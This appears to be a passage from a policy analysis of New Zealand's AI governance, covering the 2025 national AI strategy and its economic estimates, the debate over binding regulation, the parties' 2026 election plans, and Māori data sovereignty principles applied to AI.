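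That is accurate, but it is a weak argument for a light touch, because EU members follow the same principles and also have an AI-specific law. Under the principles, governments should hold people accountable for AI systems, but can decide whether to do so through guidance, a regulator or the courts. Lensen thought principles alone were "not nearly sufficient" to reduce harm, bias and inequity, and called for clear legislation and well-funded enforcement.

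### What the guidance asks of businesses

MBIE published *Responsible AI Guidance for Businesses* on the same day as the strategy. The 42-page guidance covers general business matters, such as purchasing and cybersecurity, as well as problems specific to AI.

Alistair Knott, who helped assess progress on the Algorithm Charter, summarises the strategy's advice to firms in the slides *NZ's AI Strategy*. A firm should start with easy, repetitive tasks, pick a suitable tool, and weigh the costs against the benefits. It should assess the risks in advance and plan what to do if something goes wrong. Staff need training, and should be careful about what they type into a generative AI tool. A team drawn from security, legal, privacy and communications staff should govern the firm's use of AI. The firm should also keep a person involved in big decisions and guard against automation bias, the tendency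 to accept whatever the machine suggests.

A firm that followed all of this guidance would avoid many ordinary failures. But ignoring it has no consequences unless the firm also breaks one of the general laws. Lensen found the material on detecting bias, measuring accuracy and human oversight useful, but objected that it was "entirely voluntary". Knott thought the guidance was pretty weak in calling it "good practice" to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI.

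In *NZ's AI strategy*, the lawyers Massey, Maharaj and Ferrier (2025) interpret the government's message as both reassurance for businesses and a reminder that they still had legal duties. A careful firm with a lawyer can easily reconcile the two, but a small firm that hears only the reassurance could get into legal trouble.

### Where the $76 billion comes from

Reti writes in the foreword that generative AI alone could add $76 billion to the economy by 2038, or over 15% of GDP. The figure comes from Microsoft and Accenture's *New Zealand's Generative AI opportunity* (2024). Accenture, a consultancy, did the analysis for Microsoft, which sells the Copilot tools that many New Zealand organisations use.

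The calculation had four main steps:

1. Accenture's analysts examined more than 19,000 work tasks across 400 occupations, using a task database from the US Department of Labor and New Zealand data on jobs and wages. They asked whether each task was routine, whether it needed contact between people, and whether law or custom required a human to do it. They concluded that generative AI could automate 14% of tasks and help workers with another 24%.
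2. They estimated the time saved on each task from published experiments. In one of these, ChatGPT cut the time needed for a professional writing task by an average of 40%. Across the economy, the savings came to 275 hours per worker per year by 2038, or about an hour per working day.
3. They simulated how workers would move between occupations as AI took over some of their tasks, and compared the country's total wage bill before and after. From this they derived a rise in productivity of about 15%.
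4. They applied the rise to a forecast that GDP would be $495 billion in 2038 without generative AI, phasing it in slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. An increase of a little over 15% gives $76 billion.

The $76 billion is therefore the extra output in 2038 alone, not a total built up by then. It comes from the middle of three scenarios.

| Scenario | Time to full adoption | What happens to workers | Extra GDP in 2038 |
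|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 5 years | They cannot adapt their skills, and unemployment can rise | $39 billion |
| Central | 15 years | All find work, some of it in worse jobs | $76 billion |
| Upside | 10 years | All find work, with a preference for better jobs | $102 billion |

The scenario with the fastest adoption has the smallest gain, which is awkward for a strategy that aims to speed up adoption. This does not prove that speed is harmful, because the scenarios differ in several assumptions. In the conservative case, firms use AI only to automate work, and workers who lose their jobs may not find others. Microsoft and Accenture themselves warn that rapid adoption aimed only at cutting costs would keep the benefits low. Reti's foreword gives only the central figure, and his Cabinet paper presents it as a maximum, "up to $75 billion".

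The central case makes the large assumption that no one ends up unemployed. An hour saved adds to GDP only if someone does something valuable with it. RNZ's *Government unveils its first-ever national artificial intelligence strategy* (2025) reports that Richard Wagstaff, president of the Council of Trade Unions, warned when the strategy came out that clerical and administrative workers were at high risk of losing their jobs.

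The forecast is also ambitious by New Zealand's standards. Microsoft and Accenture themselves put labour productivity growth at only 0.2% a year over the previous decade. They expected about 0.9% a year without generative AI, and the central case adds another percentage point every year until 2038. Bjork called the expected benefits "almost certainly overblown", though he offered no estimate of his own. The forecast could also be too low, because Accenture's analysts judged each task by what generative AI could do in 2024, and models can now do a good deal more.

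The study's main limitation for the argument over regulation is that none of its scenarios varies the law. It compares a New Zealand that uses generative AI with one that does not, so it cannot show how much of the $76 billion a light touch would secure or an AI Act would lose. Microsoft and Accenture did list conditions for success, including regulatory certainty, safeguards balanced with innovation, and public trust. Microsoft's press release for the study, *Generative AI expected to more than double New Zealand's productivity* (2024), estimated that at least $33 billion was at risk without better policies, skills and trust. Reti quoted the headline, but a supporter of binding rules could just as readily quote the $33 billion estimate.

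Vanessa Sorenson, who runs Microsoft's New Zealand business, later reported in *Unlocking New Zealand's $3.4 billion AI advantage* that AI applications and data centres could generate $3.4 billion by 2035. The research, by the consultancy Mandala, counted new revenue and productivity savings from those two areas, so it does not contradict the earlier estimate, though a reader who saw only one of the figures could get a very different idea of what is at stake. In *Charting Aotearoa's digital horizon*, also published later, Microsoft attributed a potential gain of up to $102 billion a year by 2038 to "independent modelling". That is the same amount as the upside case in its study with Accenture.

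### The gap between large and small firms

MBIE cites two surveys from 2024 to show that adoption "requires acceleration". In one, by the IT company Datacom, 67% of larger New Zealand businesses used some form of AI, up from 48% a year earlier. In the other, by the telecoms company Spark and the New Zealand Institute of Economic Research, 68% of small and medium businesses had no plans to evaluate or invest in AI.

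The figures are not directly comparable because the surveys asked different questions. Datacom asked about use, and "some form of AI" could mean anything from a fraud detection system to a few staff with a chatbot. Its previous survey reached 200 senior business leaders, so it reflects what managers knew. Spark and the Institute asked about plans to evaluate or invest, and a firm with no plans may still have staff who use free tools every day. Microsoft and Accenture cite a 2024 survey in which 84% of New Zealand's office workers said they used generative AI at work, but only 19% of those workers used tools their employer provided.

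MBIE also compares the 68% with Australia, where only 38% of small and medium firms said they were not planning to adopt AI. The Australian number comes from a government tracker that words its questions differently, so some of the 30-point gap may come from the wording. The surveys support the claim that large firms had taken up AI faster than small ones, but they don't show that fear of regulation was the reason. Datacom and Spark both sell technology to businesses, and Datacom had supported the light touch in *Light touch risk based AI rules make sense for Aotearoa*.

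### New money and old

The strategy mentions a lot of money, but it came with no new funding. Reti's Cabinet paper states that publishing it had no immediate financial implications. Any related activity would come out of agencies' existing budgets or out of money that the government approved separately. The main sums are as follows:

- $388 million from the May 2025 Budget, made up of $213 million for tuition and training subsidies, $64 million for science, technology and other priority subjects, and $111 million to support enrolments. This is general education funding, and some of the students will learn about AI.
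- $1.2 billion a year, which is what the government spends on science and innovation as a whole.
- $71 million for a technology platform at the Robinson Research Institute, which works on superconductors, magnets and very low temperatures.
- $12 million for a joint programme with Singapore on AI and healthy ageing. This one is specifically for AI.
- $611 million that businesses are estimated to have spent since 2019 on AI projects approved for a research tax credit. The credit is 15% of eligible spending, so its cost to the government would be at most about $92 million.

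MBIE's one-page summary of the strategy lists the $1.2 billion and the $71 million but leaves out how little of either is for AI. Lensen noted that companies would get no new money to build AI products, while universities were cutting courses and staff. Bjork called the announcement "a bit of a 'nothing burger'" because it mostly pointed to policies and investments already under way.

A supporter of the light touch could accept both points. Reti thought the government should set the right policies and lead by example, and that much of the rest was up to businesses and academics. A strategy with no spending is consistent with that view. But many of the universities, research institutes and industry groups that MBIE consulted on a draft had asked for more, including investment in national capabilities and infrastructure.

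### Catastrophic risk

The strategy does not discuss catastrophic risk. The closest it comes is a complaint that media coverage emphasising "dystopian scenarios", misuse or job losses makes businesses less certain that AI is worth the investment. MBIE does not consider how likely the worst outcomes are.

In her 2024 paper, Collins went further and told ministers that AI could amplify national security risks and make it easier to commit harm. The prime minister's department was already coordinating work on sensitive technologies, and she expected AI to feature heavily in it. She also wanted New Zealand to stay connected to international discussions on AI safety, noting that the foreign ministry had helped coordinate the country's part in a safety summit hosted by South Korea. The 2025 strategy retains a general promise to take part in international forums, especially those that improve global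 security or protect people from harmful AI.

The omission partly reflects the strategy's scope. MBIE wrote it to increase private firms' use of AI, and a company deciding whether to buy Copilot has no reason to plan for an engineered pandemic. But it is the country's only national AI strategy, and the government has published no companion document on the most serious dangers.

### Māori and the Treaty

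The strategy does not mention the Treaty either. Collins had written a paragraph about it in 2024, acknowledging that the Crown might have Treaty obligations arising from AI. After meeting the Data Iwi Leaders' Group, which represents *iwi* (tribes) on data issues, she reported a common view that the danger for Māori was missing out on AI's benefits. Reti's Cabinet paper did not mention the subject.

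The strategy does include a short case study on "cultural intellectual property". It accepts that *mātauranga Māori* (Māori knowledge) and Māori data are considered taonga, and that companies might train models on them without consent. In response, Te Puni Kōkiri, the Māori development ministry, is "exploring ways" to prevent commercial misuse. The strategy also praises Māori technology organisations such as Te Hiku Media, whose speech recognition model transcribes the Māori language with 92% accuracy.

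Experts disagreed about whether this was enough. Lensen thought leaving out the Treaty was a serious failing, because Māori face particular risks from systems designed overseas around Western values. Karaitiana Taiuru, an adviser on AI and Māori data who chairs the AI Forum's Māori panel, counted tens of references to Māori matters across the strategy documents and called them "a fair and representative consideration". He added that other laws protect Māori whether or not a strategy repeats them, and cited the Treaty clause in the Data and Statistics Act 2022.

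Both men described the documents correctly, but Taiuru's legal point is stronger for government than for business. The Act he named governs official data and statistics, while the strategy encourages private companies to buy foreign AI. The case study expresses sympathy with Māori concerns but sets no rule about consent for those companies.

### The later defence, and the replies

Business groups welcomed the strategy. Simon Bridges, chief executive of the Auckland Business Chamber and a former leader of the National Party, told RNZ that it "cuts through the fog" for small firms that did not know where to start. He called it practical and warned that the country would fall behind if it did not get moving. Wagstaff replied that a light touch would do nothing to protect workers from AI surveillance, productivity monitoring and automated management. Both could be right, because Bridges was talking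 about whether firms would buy AI and Wagstaff about how they would use it.

The politics had changed by the election campaign of late 2026. In September the head of one of the world's largest AI companies called for development to slow down, as RNZ's *Why is everyone talking about AI and the end of the world?* (2026) reported. By then New Zealand academics had published their open letter asking for regulation, and Labour was promising an Office of AI.

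National stood by the strategy. Its technology spokesperson, Penny Simmonds, called it "proportionate to the risks that are there" and warned against regulating "hypothetical scenarios", according to News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026). She wanted New Zealand to be "fast followers of good practice" and opposed a separate AI office or safety agency, preferring to spread the work across departments.

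Following other countries is a reasonable plan for a small country, since larger ones suffer the consequences of early mistakes, but someone has to choose which countries to follow. In July 2025, Lensen had suggested that New Zealand emulate the EU, whose AI Act barely regulates most low-risk uses. He thought this would hardly affect productivity unless a company was doing something risky. The EU's approach also partly addresses Collins's worry about overbroad laws, because the duties depend on what people use a system for.

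Simmonds's warning about hypothetical scenarios is somewhat persuasive against detailed rules for technology that no one has built, but less so against rules for the harms that Lensen listed in 2025, several of which had already happened. His examples included deepfakes used for bullying and creative workers losing business to systems trained on their work. National also makes an exception for electricity, where it proposes a rule to prevent a harm it expects. AI data centres would have to supply their own new, reliable power so that they do not push up prices for households.

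The ACT Party, National's coalition partner, is more enthusiastic about AI. In *Once were (AI) sceptics*, ACT called a year's progress "staggering". Its leader, David Seymour, has encouraged the agencies that fund and approve medicines to use AI so that patients get treatment faster. He has also suggested that AI could cut the cost of carrying out his Regulatory Standards Bill, which concerns how governments make rules. Lensen responded in RNZ's *Academic warns over using AI to reduce costs of Regulatory Standards Bill* (2025) that AI was no silver bullet for this.

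Seymour doubted that Labour's plan would add much, since the Department of Internal Affairs already regulates online safety. But in October 2026 he said that somebody in government should monitor developments abroad and make sure New Zealand really was a fast follower. This strengthens the government's case, because a policy of waiting for evidence needs someone whose job is to look for it. According to Collins's paper, the foreign ministry was already tracking other countries' responses to AI in 2024, but in the paper she asked it only for advice on which international initiatives New Zealand should prioritise. Seymour did not say what powers his monitor would have. Labour's *AI in New Zealand's Interests* objected that National relied too much on existing law and on decisions made by overseas technology companies, and a monitor without powers would not reduce that reliance.

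Deepfakes are a small test of how fast New Zealand follows. Lensen observed in July 2025 that even ACT, which generally dislikes regulation, wanted to make it a crime to create or share sexually explicit deepfakes without consent. The ACT MP Laura McClure wrote a bill to do so, and it passed its first reading on 20 May 2026. Supporters of the light touch favour narrow rules like this one for proven harms. But the bill came from an individual MP, not from ministers, and in late October, 15 months after Lensen's remark, it was still before a select committee.

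After the election, the strategy's future depends on coalition talks. National, ACT and New Zealand First won 65 of the 130 seats, as MacManus (2026) reported in *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*. They need the support of Opportunity, a centrist party with seven seats, to stay in power. Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori could not form a majority even with Opportunity, so their plans for AI are unlikely to replace the strategy soon.

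## The case for an AI law and an AI office

On 1 September 2025, about two months after MBIE published its strategy, a group of AI experts released an open letter asking the leaders of both main parties, Prime Minister Christopher Luxon and Labour's Chris Hipkins, to regulate AI. Andrew Lensen wrote the letter with Christopher McGavin, who runs LensenMcGavin AI with him, and Cassandra Mudgway, a senior lecturer in law at the University of Canterbury.

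More than twenty experts in fields including computer science, law and media studies initially signed the letter. The Spinoff's *Politicians are happy to use AI. Are they willing to regulate it?* later reported more than 500 signatories, including the co-leaders of the Green Party. The signatories ask for a bipartisan effort to write "risk management-based" regulation and set up a national body to oversee AI. National has since rejected a separate AI office, so the effort has not been bipartisan.

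### From harm to remedy

The signatories start from harm that AI is already doing. The Science Media Centre's *AI experts call for more regulation* quotes eight of the letter's authors and signatories explaining their views. Lensen said people told him about new cases of harm nearly every day. He listed direct harms such as deepfakes, fraud and biased decisions, and subtler ones such as carbon emissions, lost intellectual property and interference with democracy. Michael Daubs, a media scholar at the University of Otago, said the letter also covers fabricated information and breaches of privacy.

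None of the eight raised catastrophic risk. Alistair Knott came closest when he argued that New Zealand should take part in international talks on AI safety. The campaign for binding rules has therefore mostly been about present harms.

Supporters of an AI law also argue that existing law misses some of those harms. Mudgway's examples concern women and children. The Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015 can deal with some abusive posts after they appear, but Parliament passed it before generative AI could produce sexual images of real people and spread them through hundreds of accounts. The Crimes Act 1961 forbids intimate filming without consent, but only where the victim could reasonably expect privacy, a condition that doesn't fit deepfakes because the scene never happened. Mudgway also asked who the perpetrator is when a chatbot has a sexually suggestive conversation with a child. It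 could be the company that allowed the response or, absurdly, the child who typed the prompt.

Lensen similarly argued that the right to reasons for government decisions under the Official Information Act is worth much less when an AI system cannot explain its output. He told The Spinoff that judges had to stretch old statutes to cover AI, and suggested updating several, including the Bill of Rights Act, the Fair Trading Act and copyright law.

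Supporters of a light touch could accept all of this and still prefer guidance. Daubs replied that the promise of productivity and savings might tempt companies, and even government agencies, to ignore voluntary principles. The Algorithm Charter's record supports him on agencies but is much weaker evidence about companies, which risk losing customers.

The remedy is a law that puts more duties on riskier uses of AI. McGavin contrasted a spell checker, which would have few duties, with facial recognition, which would have many. A system counts as high-risk if it is likely to affect vulnerable people or fundamental rights. A firm that used a chatbot to edit its emails would have few duties, while one that used the same chatbot to reject job applicants might have to test it for bias, keep records and give applicants a way to complain. Lensen thought the EU's AI Act was a good starting point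 but more complex than New Zealand needed.

This remedy fits some of the harms on Lensen's list much better than others. A risk-based law is well suited to biased decisions, because an identifiable organisation chooses to use the system and can test it first. It would do little to prevent fraud, which is already a crime, because fraudsters will not complete risk assessments. Carbon emissions are a matter for energy policy, and payment for creative work depends on copyright. The full list supports several legal changes, and someone to coordinate them, more than it supports a single AI Act.

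Knott argued for that coordinator using the example of the Fair Digital News Bargaining Bill, which would make search companies such as Google negotiate payment with New Zealand news providers. Google had since begun to put AI summaries above its search results. The summaries draw on news stories and give readers less reason to click through to them, which makes the bill far more important. Knott said that neither side of Parliament had properly recognised this, and that a national AI body would make sure somebody did.

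The signatories disagreed on how much new law they wanted. Knott opposed a "home-grown" Act to control how multinational companies develop AI, and thought New Zealand's laws should deal with how people use AI in the country. McGavin would accept either a standalone Act or changes to existing ones. Daubs wanted binding, statutory rules, but only after careful work to find the weaknesses in current law. Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, did not choose a model and thought informed debate was more urgent. The government also says it will update existing laws when necessary, so it and the more moderate signatories disagree mainly about whether updates are needed yet and who should check.

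### Cost, duplication and rules that date

The most practical objection is that New Zealand is a small market, and a company that finds its rules expensive can sell elsewhere. Yuvaraj himself warned that companies might leave restrictive countries for permissive ones, much as they move to places with low taxes.

McGavin replied that the lack of clear rules had probably stifled innovation more than it had helped. Olivia Erdelyi, a law lecturer at the University of Canterbury, agreed that legal uncertainty was keeping adoption below the ideal level. She said studies had shown this in New Zealand, but did not name them. Ministers also blame uncertainty for slow adoption, but they propose to reduce it by promising to add little law. Either approach could reassure businesses. A promise of restraint is easier to make, but a statute can settle details that a promise leaves open, such as what testing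 a recruitment tool needs.

The signatories' view has some support within government. The Law Commission observed that the lack of a common framework for automated decisions can cause "unnecessary risk aversion" as well as poor practice. It expects clearer rules to give agencies more confidence to invest. That reasoning concerns government departments, which need legal authority for what they do. A private company can generally do anything the law does not forbid, so uncertainty may hold it back less.

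New Zealand could also reduce the cost by borrowing rules that suppliers already follow. Erdelyi recommended the EU's Act and the technical standards on AI from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, which she described as ready to implement. A company that already meets an international standard for its European customers would have little extra to do in New Zealand. McGavin warned against copying another country's law outright, because New Zealand's should give proper weight to the Treaty and Māori data sovereignty. Each local addition would make the law fit the country better, but would also add to what foreign suppliers have to check.

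A second complaint is that a new law would duplicate old ones. An employer whose software discriminates already breaks the Human Rights Act, and a second statute against the same conduct would mainly add legal work. In response, Mudgway pointed to conduct that no current offence clearly covers. A risk-based law would also make an organisation check for harm in advance, which matters when victims cannot tell that an algorithm turned them down.

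The duplication objection is strongest for government AI. The March 2026 analysis, which Lensen himself co-wrote, found that general statutes already impose the right duties on agencies. This finding is consistent with the letter, because companies have no equivalent of the Official Information Act, but it weakens the case for applying an AI-specific law to both agencies and companies.

Rules can also go out of date. A law that named particular techniques in 2022 would have missed much of what businesses now use. The risk-based model partly avoids this by regulating uses such as hiring, which will still be sensitive whatever software comes next. Someone would still have to keep the list of high-risk uses current. Standards bodies can revise technical standards without waiting for Parliament, and an oversight body could do the same with guidance. A small statute with detailed standards beneath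 it would therefore last longer than the comprehensive law that ministers have warned about.

### Two party plans

Labour launched its *AI in New Zealand's Interests Action Plan* on 9 September 2026, a year after the letter, and the Greens followed with *Safe, sovereign AI* on 12 October. News Wire summarised the main promises of the Greens' plan before the election. Both parties wanted a central office in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which coordinates the work of other departments, but neither proposed to copy the EU's Act.

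| Question | Labour | Greens |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads? | An Office of AI, with a senior minister responsible for AI | An AI office that grows into an independent AI Commission |
| May software decide alone in public services? | A person must remain accountable when a decision affects access to a service | No fully automated decisions that could make a substantive difference to someone's life |
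| What can an affected person do? | Use existing protections, which Labour would review | Challenge an AI-assisted decision, or opt out of one |
| Who examines the systems? | The office sets standards, and an expert panel advises ministers | Auditors check high-risk algorithms |
| What does the public see? | The government's programme of work on AI | Registers of the AI systems that agencies use, and labels on AI-generated content |
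| What must data centres do? | Secure renewable power, pay for their own grid connection and use less power at peak times | Undergo environmental assessment and add enough renewable generation for all their use |

### Labour's Office of AI

Labour says AI affects almost every part of government while responsibility for it is split among ministers and agencies. The Office of AI would coordinate policy, write standards for responsible use and set expectations for what agencies buy. It would also prepare a long-term workforce plan with unions and employers, and watch for emerging risks.

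Those are useful jobs, but none would let the office fine a company or stop an agency from switching on a system. Its influence would come from its position near the prime minister and from government purchasing. Government is a large customer, so if every agency asked a supplier for evidence that its system was fair, the supplier would have a commercial reason to provide it. The effect would depend on whether "expectations" meant conditions in a contract or something agencies could ignore.

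Labour would set up the office from existing resources, which it says would avoid a new layer of bureaucracy. *Labour unveils AI Action Plan* (2026), a summary by the law firm MinterEllisonRuddWatts, notes that the policy document gives no cost for any of the measures. Reuben Davidson, the party's technology spokesperson, could not give one at the launch. The office could have the same problem as the Government Digital Delivery Agency, which has limited influence over what other agencies buy. A small office with borrowed staff would need strong backing from its minister to do better.

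The plan draws heavily on a framework that the Australian government announced on 15 July 2026, which also includes an Office of AI, protection for creative work and enforceable standards for data centres, according to MinterEllisonRuddWatts. Hipkins told reporters that matching Australia would help businesses and creative workers who operate in both countries, IT Brief New Zealand reported. This is a good answer to the objection about a small market, because a company could prepare for both countries at once. It is harder to reconcile with Labour's wish for New Zealand to set its own rules rather than accept those made elsewhere, because a country of five million will do most of the adjusting when it aligns with a much larger neighbour.

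Labour would look for gaps in current law, strengthen protections where needed, and review how privacy, consumer and employment law apply to AI, but it does not promise an AI-specific law. The Privacy Commissioner had been asking for much of that review since 2024. Labour also wants more businesses to use AI and would pay for a fund to help small firms adopt it safely. Davidson said the plan would supersede the 2025 strategy, but the two have much in common.

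### The online safety regulator

The outgoing government had planned a regulator for its ban on social media for under-16s. Labour would widen that regulator's job to cover online safety across platforms. The regulator would start inside the Department of Internal Affairs, and Labour says it could later become independent because the issues are important.

The regulator would address the harms that worry Mudgway most, since scams, sexual deepfakes and threats to children mostly reach people through platforms. When a victim has little chance of finding an anonymous abuser, a regulator can still approach the platform. Labour's proposal gives the regulator a broader mandate than the department has now, which partly answers David Seymour's objection. But the plan does not say what the regulator could order a platform to do or what penalties it could impose, so it is unclear whether a company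 as large as Meta would respond.

The Green Party's 2026 digital policy manifesto, *Technology helping, not harming*, is more specific about duties. It proposes a "Digital Duty of Care" that would require social media platforms to be open about their algorithms and run complaints systems that people can use. An independent national regulator would enforce it. The party also promises higher penalties for privacy breaches and stronger enforcement powers for the Privacy Commissioner. Because the Commissioner is an existing regulator, these powers could be used sooner than those of a new body.

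### Who answers for a decision

Labour objects to a law change that allows automated decisions at the Ministry of Social Development, which pays benefits. Labour's plan would keep a person accountable whenever a government decision affects someone's access to a service. The plan's question-and-answer page goes further, saying AI will not be allowed to make decisions about people's lives on its own.

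These two promises would work differently in practice. Suppose a welfare agency's software suspends a payment whenever it detects a likely overpayment. A rule about accountability would still allow automatic suspensions, as long as a named manager answered for the software and its mistakes. A rule against AI deciding on its own would require an official to consider each case before the money stopped. The second rule protects the beneficiary better but takes much more staff time, and Labour has not said which it would write into law.

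The Greens chose the stricter version. They would forbid full automation of anything in a public service that could make a substantive difference to someone's life, though software could still renew a library card. But an agency could comply with this ban by having an official approve 300 decisions a day without properly reviewing them. MBIE's staff did something similar when they mostly accepted Copilot's first drafts. Human decision-makers need enough time to disagree with the software and a reason to do so.

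The Greens' proposed right to challenge a decision would help with this. The Official Information Act already entitles people to the reasons for a decision about them, but reasons alone do not change the result. A right to challenge would let someone whose payment stopped ask for a review. The right to opt out would demand more of agencies. An agency would have to keep a human process running alongside the automated one, and if it had already cut the staff who did that work, it would have to rehire some of them.

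### From office to commission

The Green plan would start with an office close to the prime minister and later turn it into an independent commission. That order makes sense. An office inside the prime minister's department can get ministries to cooperate, but its staff would find it awkward to tell the public that a system a minister supports discriminates. An independent commission could do so more easily, as the Privacy Commissioner does now. It would also have less access to decisions before ministers make them, so the government would still need somebody else to coordinate policy.

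Public registers and outside audits would fill the two main gaps in the Algorithm Charter. A register would let people find out that an agency uses a ranking tool, an audit would test whether the tool treats people fairly, and the right to challenge would let them act on the audit's findings. Each measure is weaker without the others. Few people would read a register on its own, and a right to challenge is of little use to someone who doesn't know that an algorithm was involved.

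Labour's plan has fewer of these oversight measures. It promises "consistency and transparency" across the public service, and its enlarged expert panel would report directly to ministers, with members from unions, the arts, small business and *iwi* as well as technical and legal experts. But the panel would advise ministers rather than audit agencies, and Labour does not commit to a public register. Experience with the Charter suggests that the Green plan is more likely to let outsiders examine government algorithms. It would also cost more, and agencies that objected to reviewing their algorithms in 2019 would probably object again.

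### What the plans would do about frontier AI

Neither plan is mainly about the most capable models. Labour's does not mention frontier AI or catastrophic risk. It sets five tests for decisions on AI, which ask whether:

- people other than the technology's owners share the gains
- workers have a say in how their workplaces use AI
- a human oversees government decisions that affect people's lives
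- AI companies use energy, water and land responsibly
- New Zealanders keep control of their data, creative work and infrastructure.

A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might pass all five.

Labour's Office of AI could still work on catastrophic risk, since it would identify emerging risks. Labour also promises to align standards with Australia and to work with Pacific countries on shared safety and security problems. A minister who took catastrophic risk seriously could begin work on it under that mandate, but Labour's promises would not require it. Labour is firm that the country cannot "press pause on AI" and should not try, which matters to people who want AI development to slow down.

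In July 2026, after the approval of the Datagrid data centre in Southland, the Greens called for a different kind of pause, a one-year halt to consents for new AI data centres so that the government could write rules on their use of power and water. Hipkins opposed that too. The halt would have protected New Zealand's electricity supply, but it would hardly have slowed foreign companies' development of frontier models, because they could build elsewhere.

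The Green plan's clearest commitment on a severe danger is that New Zealand should refuse to buy or deploy autonomous weapons, which would bind the country's own forces. The Greens would also encourage research on large language models built in and for New Zealand, to reduce dependence on foreign vendors. Such models might give agencies more control over how their tools are trained, but they would be unlikely to approach the frontier, given the cost that led MBIE to recommend adopting foreign models. None of the commitments in News Wire's summary would require anyone to test a frontier model before releasing it in New Zealand.

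These plans only partly address Knott's argument for a national body. He said other countries increasingly discuss AI through their AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and advise on their risks. New Zealand has no such institute and misses some of those discussions. Labour's office would coordinate policy, which is the domestic part of the job he described, but the plan does not propose an institute or give the office the staff to test models.

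### The election and the coalition talks

The election of 7 November 2026 made both plans much less likely. Even if Opportunity's seven members voted with Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori for an AI law, they would have only 65 of the 130 votes. Parliament treats a tied vote as lost, so the bill would need support from at least one member of the governing parties.

The governing parties hold the other 65 seats, so they cannot pass a bill alone either. This gives Opportunity a good deal of power over what the next government does. No government had formed by the final count on 27 November, so no coalition agreement had confirmed or changed the 2025 strategy.

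The likely partners had said little that would commit them to a position. When the Science Media Centre asked parties about AI and other science policies for its *2026 Election Q&A* (2026), National missed the deadline, ACT declined to take part and New Zealand First said it had yet to finalise its policy in many areas. But Seymour wants someone in government to watch developments overseas, which is close to one of the jobs Labour gave its office.

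An AI office would be easier to secure in coalition talks than an AI law. A prime minister can set up a unit in their own department without asking Parliament, so a single line in the coalition agreement would be enough. A right to challenge decisions or a regulator with power to fine platforms would need legislation, which would require votes from parties that campaigned for a light touch.

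## Māori data sovereignty and authority over AI

Labour and the Greens would run AI policy from the prime minister's department, and National would leave it with existing agencies. Under any of these plans, ministers and officials would have the final say over the government's data about Māori. Advocates of Māori data sovereignty think policy should start instead with who has authority over the data and the systems built from it, and only then consider how risky the systems are. They would object to a speech tool whose developer had taken recordings of Māori speakers without permission, even if the tool were accurate, secure and popular.

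Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network that criticised the draft Algorithm Charter, uses the term "Māori data sovereignty" to mean that Māori data should be subject to Māori governance, wherever it is stored. It distinguishes this from the usual meaning of data sovereignty, which is that data falls under the laws of the country that stores it. If a hospital moved its records from a data centre in Sydney to one in Auckland, they would come under New Zealand law, but Māori would still not govern their data if hospital managers alone decided how to use it.

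### From the Treaty to the data

*Māori Data Governance Model* (Kukutai, Campbell-Kamariera and colleagues, 2023) bases Māori authority over data on the Māori text of the Treaty, which guarantees chiefly authority over taonga. The Waitangi Tribunal's report on the Wai 262 claim concluded that *te reo Māori* (the Māori language) and mātauranga Māori are taonga that the Crown must actively protect. Data records part of that knowledge, and Māori need other data to exercise their authority and pass it on to later generations. Kukutai and colleagues conclude that Māori data is itself a taonga, so authority over it belongs to Māori and the Crown must protect it, including by influencing what private companies do with it.

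The step from knowledge to data is the hardest to defend, because the definition of Māori data is so broad. It covers any digital information about, from or connected to Māori, including information about places and the environment. That includes a recording of an elder explaining a place name, which is plainly mātauranga (traditional knowledge), but also a note that a Māori person missed a dental appointment, which few people would describe that way.

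In its 2021 report on the Trans-Pacific trade agreement (Wai 2522), the Waitangi Tribunal recognised Māori rights and interests in the digital domain as part of mātauranga. It said the Crown had "a heightened duty" to protect them because the field changes so quickly, but it did not specify which kinds of data are taonga in their own right. The findings strongly support the Māori claim over language and traditional knowledge, but leave open the claim over much of the data in government databases. They also don't bind ministers, who do not always follow the Tribunal.

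Kukutai and colleagues have another argument that covers ordinary records, even those that are not taonga. People cannot govern themselves without good information about themselves, and the government's information about Māori has often been poor. The 2018 census missed more than 30% of the Māori population. Stats NZ filled the gap with other government data, which left the figures on iwi membership too weak for many purposes.

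Good records can also be used to study the wrong question. In 2010 the Ministry of Social Development studied how many adult offenders had been in contact with child welfare or youth justice services, to identify children who might become "high-cost, high-harm" clients. The models did not include ethnicity, but they disproportionately affected Māori, who are over-represented in the justice system. They also left out case notes and any account of the children's circumstances. Privacy and discrimination law might not have prevented this. Someone with authority over the data could have objected to the question before analysts began work.

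Māori authority over data differs from ownership in the usual commercial sense. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reported on a workshop by the technologist Amber Craig, who describes information as a living taonga that people look after but do not own. On this view, a company cannot acquire a tribal recording outright by paying the person who has the tape, because that person is only its guardian.

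### Six principles and an AI developer

Te Mana Raraunga's *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018) does not mention AI, but its six principles apply to any use of data. A company that wanted to train a voice assistant on 1,000 hours of Māori radio, for example, would have to do a lot to follow them.

| Principle | What it means | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| *Rangatiratanga* (authority) | Māori control the creation, use and reuse of Māori data, and it stays in New Zealand whenever possible | Agree terms with the right communities before training, and keep the recordings in the country if it can |
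| *Whakapapa* (relationships) | All data has a genealogy, which its labels should preserve | Record where each programme came from, who took part and why someone made it |
| *Whanaungatanga* (obligations) | Individual rights need balancing against those of the group, and anyone who holds data is accountable to the people it came from | Answer to the speakers' communities as well as to the speakers |
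| *Kotahitanga* (collective benefit) | Māori should gain from the data, individually and together | Share the benefits, and train and hire Māori staff |
| *Manaakitanga* (reciprocity) | Uses of data should uphold people's dignity and rest on free, prior and informed consent | Ask first, and check that the assistant does not demean Māori |
| *Kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) | Māori custom guides access, and Māori decide what is open and what is restricted | Leave out restricted material, and return for permission before a new use such as cloning voices |

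Consent would be the most disruptive requirement for a frontier developer, which collects text and audio from across the web and could not ask everyone who appears in it. But the principles allow looser forms of consent if stronger governance makes up for them, so a company might negotiate with a representative body instead.

Storage is another awkward case. The Open University's *Cultural Case Study* asks students whether rangatiratanga would have obliged OpenAI to move its training infrastructure. The words "whenever possible" give a company some discretion, and one with all its chips in the United States would no doubt say that moving wasn't possible.

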